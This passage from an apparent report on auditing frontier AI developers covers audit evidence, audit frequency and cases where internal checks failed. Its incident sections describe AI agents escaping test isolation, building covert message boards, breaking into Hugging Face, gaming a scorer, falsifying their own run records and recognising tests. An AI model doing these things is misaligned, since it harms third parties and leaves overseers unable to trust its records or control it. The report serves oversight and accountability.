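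Operational information, which comes from interviews, incident records and watching people work, might show that the officer received the checklist two hours before the launch and signed it without reading it. Technical information, which includes weights, system logs and raw test results, might show that the company released a different version of the model from the one the evaluators had tested.

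The information that best shows whether controls work is also the most dangerous to leak. An organisation chart is of little use to an attacker, but a detailed description of a filter could help someone get around it, and a leak of the weights would be worse. If a company shares only structural and procedural information, its auditors can assess how the controls are designed but not whether they work. Gomez and colleagues cite the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

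A company can reduce the danger by giving auditors different levels of access. In the two-tier scheme that Gomez and colleagues outline, general auditors read policies and governance documents on the company's ordinary systems. Only technical auditors see weights, red-team logs and the results of dangerous-capability tests, and only in a clean room. This is a computing environment with no outside network, where auditors cannot copy text, connect a drive or capture the screen. For the most sensitive material, auditors may have to work in a secure room at the company's headquarters. The company can also limit how long they have access and how many requests they can send to a model.

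These limits affect what the auditors can find. If they are allowed to send a model 1,000 requests a day for ten days, and the model misbehaves once in 100,000 answers, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. The security team needs the clean room's logs to detect theft, but if the model's engineers can read them too, they can learn which prompts the auditors use and train the model to do well on them. Someone outside the team under audit should control access to both the clean room and its logs.

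Auditors can answer some technical questions without handling the sensitive material. For example, Gomez and colleagues propose checking that the released model is identical to the one that passed the safety evaluations. Security staff can calculate a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from each model's weights while the auditors watch. If even one number in the weights differs, the codes will almost certainly differ too.

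If auditors can't get enough evidence, professional standards allow them to give only "limited assurance", a weaker statement than the usual "reasonable assurance". A director may not notice the difference, so the audit report should begin with what the auditors requested but did not receive. The chief audit executive should also be able to report a refusal to the board while the audit is still under way.

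### How quickly findings age

An audit describes controls as they were when the auditors examined them. How current a company's audits are depends partly on how often it reconsiders what to audit (planning frequency) and how often auditors return to the same subject (execution frequency).

Planning mostly takes the chief audit executive's time and requires few other resources. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and advises reviewing it every quarter. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with regular updates the minimum for a frontier developer. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its models. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A company that set its audit plan in September and didn't update it might have given its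 defences against hacking too low a priority for another year.

Audits are expensive to carry out. In most industries, auditors return to high-risk areas about once a year and may leave low-risk areas for two or three years. Even in dangerous industries, few companies repeat a full audit every quarter. For urgent problems, auditors can do a rapid review, which covers a narrow question in six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance.

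Anthropic's 2026 releases show how short six weeks can be. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, published results for Opus 5 on 24 July. The next large model, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September according to the technology site 9to5Mac, and Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* dates Opus 5.5 to 22 September. Taking these as the release dates, the gaps were 45, 39 and 21 days:

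(45 + 39 + 21) / 3 = 35 days

The next gap was longer. Anthropic's *Announcements* dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, 48 days after Opus 5.5, which brings the average gap to about 38 days. A rapid review takes 42 to 56 days, so auditors who started one on the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1 would have finished between 13 and 27 October. By then, the company had released Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

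Auditors can still keep up if they work on more than one model at once. With a release every 38 days and reviews of 42 to 56 days, one or two reviews would be in progress at any time. Auditors could also start before a launch. Staffing is the harder limit. If the audits of the hacking evaluation and the filter each take one person 100 days, as in the sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, repeating both for nine or ten releases a year would take about 1,900 days of work, or nearly nine full-time auditors for one type of risk.

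An audit of a method also stays useful for longer than an audit of a score. Directors can learn little about Fable 5.2 from the number of hacking tasks that Fable 5 solved. But a finding that the evaluators routinely give models too few attempts will also apply to the next model, unless the evaluators change how they work. An audit plan should therefore name the evaluation, so that the auditors can examine it with whichever model is due for release.

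But methods can go out of date too. Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any of its other recent models to voice suspicion that they were being tested, which made their behaviour in ordinary use harder to assess. It expects the problem to grow. An auditor who approved the testing method in September would have had to reconsider it in November.

The table combines the advice of Gomez and colleagues on audit frequency with Anthropic's average gap of 38 days.

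| Audit level | Annual | Quarterly or half-yearly | Ad hoc, in six to eight weeks | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine or ten releases between audits, so scores are soon out of date | Two to five releases between audits; worth the cost for the most dangerous capabilities | After a new kind of jailbreak, though another model may come out first | Can rerun tests on every version, but people must judge whether the tests are any good |
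| System | Enough for stable controls, such as rules on who can enter a server room | For monitoring that changes often, or after a serious failure | After a missed alert or a gap in the logs | The best fit, for example to check that filters and logs are switched on |
| Governance | Usually enough | To follow up a serious breach of the release rules | After a launch without the required approval | Can flag a missing signature, but not a careless one |

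Even governance audits may need repeating sooner at a fast-growing company. Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, according to a press report that Gomez and colleagues cite. At that rate of growth, someone the auditors interviewed about release decisions may have a different job six months later.

### When delay is worth its cost

Executives and senior researchers may find internal auditors distracting and bureaucratic, as Schuett concedes, and may resist an audit that could expose flaws in their own work. A better objection is that audits take up staff time. The people who can explain a dangerous-capability test are usually those who run it, and they are busiest just before a launch. If they spend that week answering auditors' questions, they may test the model less thoroughly. Gomez and colleagues therefore want companies to reserve frequent audits for areas that change quickly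 or carry high stakes.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because a developer loses sales while a competitor launches and customers keep the older model with its faults. Mynavi News reports, for instance, that Fable 5.2 blocked fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 while its defences stayed equally strong. A delay can also come at a bad time for the company's finances. Anthropic began presenting its planned share sale to investors the day after it released Fable 5.2. The dates do not show that one influenced the other, but an auditor who asked for two more weeks at such a time would have to withstand criticism.

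Schuett replies that some delay is in society's interest. If auditors find that a company has assessed a model's risks badly, the audit is meant to make the company repeat the assessment, even if that takes weeks. He adds that developers may also benefit from the delay, because a rushed release can be expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration in 2023.

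The Bard case is weak support for the claim about developers. Investors were reacting to an embarrassing error, and they might not punish an impressive model with inadequate safeguards. Schuett's point about society is stronger, because outsiders would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous release and lose little if it were postponed. That point justifies the time a company spends fixing a fault or repeating a bad test, but not three weeks waiting for someone to approve access to the logs. A company could record the two kinds of delay separately, so the board can see whether an audit held up a launch because of what the auditors found or because they could not get started.

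## Cases in which internal checks failed

A company repairs a hidden fault only if someone looks for it and finds it, a person with the power to act hears about it, and the repair works. As an illustration, if each of these four steps succeeded nine times in ten and the failures were unrelated, the company would repair only about 66% of its hidden faults. Asking which step failed is a useful way to compare real cases. Equifax and Wells Fargo both had internal auditors, and US officials later examined what came of their work. The cases from AI companies all date from 2026 and mostly involve engineers, monitoring software and security staff.

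### Equifax knew about the weakness for two years

Until 2015, the credit agency Equifax had no separate written policy on patching, which means installing updates that close known security holes in software. SecurityWeek reports that Equifax introduced the policy in April of that year and then audited its systems. The auditors found a backlog of more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*. *US Senate delivers scathing report on Equifax breach* (Bushell-Embling, 2019) reports that they also found Equifax was not following its new policy.

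This was good audit work, but Equifax did no further audit to check whether it had closed the gap.

In March 2017, the foundation that oversees Apache Struts, an open-source program Equifax used, released a patch for a serious security flaw. Equifax did not apply it in time, and in May attackers used the flaw to break in. They went unnoticed until late July, although they sent thousands of queries to the company's databases. Fortune (2018) reports that the attack lasted 76 days and exposed the data of 148 million people.

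In 2015, the auditors found that Equifax was bad at installing patches, which is why this vulnerability later stayed open. They could not have identified the vulnerability itself, because Apache had not yet issued a patch for it. In its December 2018 report, the House oversight committee also concluded that Equifax had known about its patching problems since the 2015 audit. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an auditor who reports in March that engineers take two months to block a known jailbreak. If nobody speeds up the process, it hardly matters that she could not have predicted the jailbreak someone uses in June.

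The Hill's *Senate panel accuses Equifax of neglecting cybersecurity ahead of 2017 breach* reports that Mark Begor, who became chief executive after the breach, objected that a company can suffer a breach even if it has a security programme and takes security seriously. That is generally true, but the Senate investigators also based their finding of neglect on a two-year-old audit that described the weakness.

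A second audit might have led to a repair, or managers might have left its findings unresolved too. The case shows that an internal audit can find the right problem without preventing harm, but not how often follow-up audits work.

### Wells Fargo and its chief auditor

Under pressure to meet sales targets, branch employees at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Unlike most AI developers, the bank had all three lines of the Three Lines Model, including a large audit department under a chief auditor, David Julian.

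In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, brought charges against Julian and Paul McLinko, an executive audit director who worked under him. GRIP's *OCC settles with ex-Wells Fargo internal auditors for $150,000* summarises the charges as failure to detect, document and escalate the sales practices. In a recommended decision published by the OCC (2022), the judge found that Julian, as head of the third line, had "failed to timely identify the root cause" of the misconduct.

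Auditors can check that a bank properly handles each dismissal for breaking sales rules without ever asking why there are so many. Finding the root cause here would have required them to examine the targets and bonuses that senior managers had designed. An AI developer's auditors could make the same mistake if they checked that engineers had fixed each cheating model but never asked what in the training rewarded cheating.

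The people between the branches and the auditors made auditing harder. The OCC (2025) found that Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch division's risk officer, had failed to challenge the bonus scheme and repeatedly downplayed the misconduct between 2013 and 2016. It also found that she had given OCC examiners false or incomplete information in 2015. If she described the problem to the bank's auditors in the same way, they would have had to distrust a colleague whose job was to manage that risk.

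How much Julian knew, and when, remained in dispute. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he says he made a 2018 statement to the OCC "with the benefit of hindsight". By his account, the bank's leaders put him on paid leave because they saw him as part of the solution. A new chief executive then decided Julian should retire.

The OCC ruled against both auditors in its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), imposing penalties of $7 million on Julian and $1.5 million on McLinko. Both appealed, then settled in April 2025 for $100,000 and $50,000 (OCC, 2025) and accepted personal cease-and-desist orders. The settlement ended the appeal, so no court decided whether a chief auditor should be penalized for failing to find a cause that others were playing down.

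Julian had a much stronger position at his company than any known in-house reviewer has at an AI developer. If the OCC was right about him, his department still failed to find the cause, even though his position was protected.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gave AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) a series of programs to break into. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the agents from reaching the internet or each other. The agents got around the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

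The dates in OpenAI's August technical report show that people inside the company had noticed parts of the problem well before then.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages on an internal service that they were supposed to use only for installing software. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet through it. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

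On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents had an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which went down on 4 July. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and told the supplier about the flaw the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. On 11 July, they got into Hugging Face.

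People at OpenAI found something at least three times, but what they knew did not reach the colleagues who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May.

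OpenAI's repair was also too narrow, because it closed the route the agents had used to gain control but did not change their tendency to look for such routes. Some of the agents came from a model that had trained while the earlier message board was in use, and they found another way to build one within about a day of the restart. Before resuming the test, OpenAI could have run the agents in a closed copy of the rebuilt system to see whether they would try again.

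OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI used software to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Until the incident, this monitoring focused on models that helped OpenAI's staff write code, and less on training and tests. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing.

The test was also faulty. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the people who built the test had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer who questioned the test before the run might have removed the agents' main reason to look for a way around it, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

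Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about other activity led its staff to credentials that the agents had taken from Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

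Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is a sensible change, because on 27 June staff saw no need to stop the test and it continued.

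OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so testing them against it is a little like rerunning an audit after engineers have trained on its prompts. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do in June.

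### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, talked at some length to nine of its researchers and studied the full records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

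By one estimate, about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues also gave a different account of the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report mainly describes agents that wanted to find solutions to their tasks online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer into accepting a cheat. Of 100 agents they looked at that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% seemed mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in the solutions or other agents' records. An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. OpenAI's shorter account also mentions the scorer, and adds that the check the agents were trying to get past did not exist in its version of the test. The difference in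 motive affects the fix, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that is trying to learn how the scorer works.

A third finding is that in at least 96 runs, or about 7%, an agent made its record show something other than what it had done. These experiments were small and easy to spot, and the investigators found no case in which an agent did this to hide something important. OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation attempts it had seen affected the logs that its scorers and monitors rely on. The finding and OpenAI's statement may refer to different logs, but nobody has publicly reconciled them. An auditor who relies on logs would want to know which is right.

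The investigators also searched all the records for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had considered it.

Their access improved because they kept asking. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They calculated that these covered a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own check put the share at about 30%. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, selected by a simpler rule, which raised the share above 90%. They discovered the falsified records only on the third visit, when they had this larger set. If they had published after the second visit, their report would have left out one of its most worrying findings.

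The investigation still had serious limits. The investigators had too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, though Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed them to quote the agents' reasoning verbatim only thirty times. They state that no important information is missing except where they say so. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions.

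The investigation's scope is the most important limit on what it shows about how internal checks failed. Fortune (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigators were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Claims about what staff noticed in May, why they let the test continue on 27 June and what the leaders knew on 5 July therefore rest on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike worked as OpenAI's adviser.

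In a letter to OpenAI, US Representative Greg Casar objected to the arrangement's narrow scope and to the "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. METR itself had set out a broader standard in July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's repairs would work, and expected this to take weeks or months.

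### Who noticed first in the other incidents

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during a test accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review its training records. OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a publicly listed address.

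Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI started looking late and then took at least ten more days to tell the government that its system had a weakness.

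OpenAI has since given a faster warning at least once. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says that real-time monitoring of training allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI is also reviewing tests back to November 2025 and has notified more than 100 organisations. The review costs over $500,000 a day, more than the value of all the model access that METR and Redwood used.

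Outsiders uncovered another case. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on research by the Nightingale collective, which concluded that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. When the wiki's moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others how to carry on. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, though the names alone would be weak evidence because anyone can choose one.

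Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The first of these evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure on 30 July. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had since searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites.

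| Incident | Date of the event | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message boards and forbidden internet access inside OpenAI | From May 2026 | A team at OpenAI, in late May | Late May, but the leaders of the 5 July response did not know | 5 August, at a security conference |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
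| Medicare statistics | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | August | The Australian government on 10 September |
| German wiki | About two months, including June | The wiki's moderators, by June | Unclear | Independent researchers reported it by early September |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Unclear | Unclear, but by 30 July | The public on 30 July |

The table covers only known incidents. It would not include a model's break-in if the system's owner never noticed it and the developer has not reviewed that day's records.

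### Would internal auditors have caught them?

In these AI cases, controls, monitoring and communication between teams failed. The cases do not show that an internal audit function failed, because Schuett had found no sign of one at any leading developer in 2024, and OpenAI's account does not describe one being involved in this case. OpenAI names two bodies that reviewed the investigation and the repairs: its Safety Advisory Group, which advises management, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

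The cases also do not show that an internal audit function would have prevented anything. The dates suggest that it would have been too slow to give warning. If auditors had started a rapid review on 26 May, when agents were already reaching the internet, and taken the usual six to eight weeks, they would have finished between 7 and 21 July. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, only four days after OpenAI restarted the tests.

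Auditors might have been more useful earlier in the year. They could have asked which tests ran without safeguards, what shared services the agents could reach, and whether anyone read the agents' reasoning. They could also have staged a false alarm on a weekend to see whether it reached someone with the authority to stop a run. On Saturday, 27 June, a real alarm reached people who decided not to stop the run. An auditor who had read the rules for on-call staff beforehand might have noticed that they included no instructions for when agents started passing messages to each other.

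But these suggestions come from people who already know what happened. Julian made the same complaint about the case against him. In April, an auditor at OpenAI would have had many other things to examine and no previous attack of this kind to cite. At Equifax, auditors did find the weakness in advance, but the company did not fix it.

### When internal tests stop a release

Internal checks sometimes do hold a model back. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October.

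According to this account, ordinary safety testing produced the finding and management acted on it. There is no sign that an audit team checked the tests or that directors forced the decision. The case is still a success for internal checks, and a fairly expensive one for OpenAI. It supports the claim that employees can find a fault before launch and get a company to respond, but it provides little evidence about whether auditors who report to the board add anything when testers are good and executives are willing to act.

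The timing also makes it hard to tell how much the tests mattered. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and broken into another company, so a new model that might do the same would have been difficult to release under any process. OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack on 25 July, but it was responding to an incident that had already harmed someone else.

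Better evidence would be a case in which testers had passed a model, internal auditors found that the tests were too weak, and the directors delayed the launch until someone repeated them. Such cases may exist, but a company has little reason to announce that it nearly released a model on the basis of a bad test, while a victim like Hugging Face has good reason to announce a break-in. Public cases therefore probably make internal checks look worse than they are. Nobody outside the companies knows by how much, because they don't know how many launches internal reviewers have delayed.

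## What an outside auditor adds, and when internal audit is not enough

An outside auditor can recheck work that a company's employees have already checked, and may be able to report to people the company does not control. How well outsiders do this depends partly on who chooses them. Stein and colleagues distinguish four types of auditor: a public body that sends its own inspectors, as an aviation regulator does; a private firm appointed by the government; a private firm that the government lets the audited company select; and the company's internal auditor. The table summarises their comparison and adds a column on credibility, which they did not rate.

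| Auditor | Independence | Competence | Access | Resources | Credibility with the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Faces public scrutiny | Has to build it, which is easier when the public cares about the risk | Legal powers and security clearances | Hard to adjust quickly | High, if its staff have the skills |
| Firm that a government appoints | Must do good work to win the next contract | Specialist | Depends on security clearance | Public tendering makes it inflexible | Fairly high |
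| Firm that the company selects | May be lenient to win the next contract | Specialist | Depends on security clearance | Flexible | Depends on who pays and what it may publish |
| Internal auditor | Serves private interests | Knows the product | Inside access | Available at once | Low |

These are simplified types, and real auditors may not match them. Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest because they also sell consulting, and that any auditor can acquire skills or access it lacks. Stein and colleagues did not measure which auditors did the best audits.

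The column on access is already slightly out of date. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to tools and systems broadly comparable to those its own risk assessment teams use. This required Anthropic's consent but no legal powers.

Outsiders may also know more than the developer about a particular danger. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes specialised knowledge as one of their main contributions. For example, a developer's team may consist mostly of machine-learning researchers, while a biosafety organisation knows which laboratory steps a would-be attacker is likely to get wrong.

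### Why a second auditor may miss the same flaw

Two audits are better than one only if the auditors fail for different reasons. Let p1 be the share of flaws that the internal auditor misses and p2 the share that the external auditor misses. The correlation between their misses, ρ (rho), is 0 if a miss by one auditor makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. It is 1 if they miss exactly the same flaws. The share of flaws that gets past both is

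P(both miss) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The first term is how often both would miss a flaw by coincidence. The second is how much more often they both miss one because they have the same weaknesses.

Suppose each auditor misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are uncorrelated, both auditors miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of flaws. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8 percentage points, so both miss 12%. The outside auditor then misses 60% of the flaws that the internal auditor missed.

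A less skilled outside auditor can be the better choice if the flaws they miss are unrelated to the ones the internal auditor misses. If the internal auditor misses 20% of flaws and the outsider misses 40%, only 8% go undetected by both.

Some correlation between what the internal and outside auditors miss is hard to avoid, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of all flaws are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each auditor misses 40% of the rest, or 20% overall. Even if the two never speak to each other, both will miss the same 16% of the hard flaws, or 8% of all flaws, which is a correlation of 0.25. The correlation can also be negative, for instance if the outsider begins with whatever the internal auditors left out. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for auditors of frontier models.

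Internal and outside auditors are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share data or tests, or if the same organisation pays them. If a company's incident log omits a break-in, everyone who relies on the log will miss it. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, an outsider who repeats the test will get the same reassuring result. Auditors who rely on the same AI tool can also miss the same problems. Anthropic had a model scan its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends using several different models for such scans, ideally with human checks, because a single model could overlook something important.

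Two auditors who depend on the same company for income may both find a flaw and play it down. To someone who reads only their reports, this looks the same as if both had missed it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can add to an in-house check. The first review covered the 2025 sabotage report by Bowman and colleagues.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), work began on 20 August 2025 and took about ten weeks. Anthropic showed METR the full report, including the passages it withheld from the public, and a draft of the critique by its own Stress-Testing team. METR also saw samples of data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy.

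METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not directly penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. This mattered because a model trained that way may keep the intentions and stop writing about them. Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

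METR had to take Anthropic's word for other information that it could not directly verify. This included estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers and let METR contact them and others privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's answers. A developer that wanted to deceive METR could probably have done so.

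METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR still thought the model might pursue bad aims without putting them into words. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its tests. The exercises in which auditors found planted faults did not reassure METR much, because those faults were broad and easy to trigger.

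METR compared the public report with the full one and judged the redactions reasonable. An outsider is useful here because the public cannot check the redacted passages and has little reason to trust the company's own description of them.

METR's reviews of the 2026 reports were more critical. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. It asked them whether better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR objected that the follow-up might have pressured the five.

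METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found two more problems. First, one of the five had never directly answered the question again, so Anthropic's summary was inaccurate. Second, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so it could mean anything from almost no chance to nearly even odds. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary.

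METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but wrote that the evidence in the risk report was inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only that evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Directors deciding whether to launch a model cannot wait for evidence from public use.

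Anthropic could have vetoed both 2026 reviews but didn't. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the sabotage report, one on the original text and one on Anthropic's revision, so readers can see which objections Anthropic answered. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after the revision.

### How much assurance an audit gives

A company can truthfully say that outsiders have audited it whether they spent a week reading its policies or a year testing its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such cases, with higher levels giving readers more reason to trust the findings. The lowest level is a time-limited audit, and the highest requires continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's 2025 review was far from the highest level because it relied on answers that METR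 could not verify.

The proposal recommends the lowest level, AAL-1, as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The highest levels need more technical work before anyone can apply them. At every level, the auditor should examine more than the products on sale, because harm can also come from weak information security, poor safety decisions and models that a company uses only internally.

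In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed a narrower check, the third-party compliance review, in which an outsider assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. If the framework requires tests every six months, the reviewer checks that they took place and that the right people saw the results. Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedural commitments is a limited version of such a review. A compliance review needs less technical skill than testing a model and would help a board that suspects its policy isn't being followed, but a developer with a weak framework could pass every time.

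### Outsiders with a desk inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators would watch training, question staff and trace problems to their source, much as internal auditors are supposed to, but they would work for another organisation.

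The companies and the evaluators then argued over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be free to publish key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One idea was for employees to watch the evaluators work, which would also show the company what the evaluators were testing. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over the full text of reports.

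Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

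The 15 October agreement with METR is much stronger. METR may publish without approval, subject to redactions in a few categories such as customer data and details of model design. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also tell the public whether it thinks a redaction is justified. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

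OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Transluce examines how models behave and how people test them, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Six people; publishes without approval, with narrow redactions |
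| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores for its actions | Chooses its own priorities within that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
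| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly helps OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

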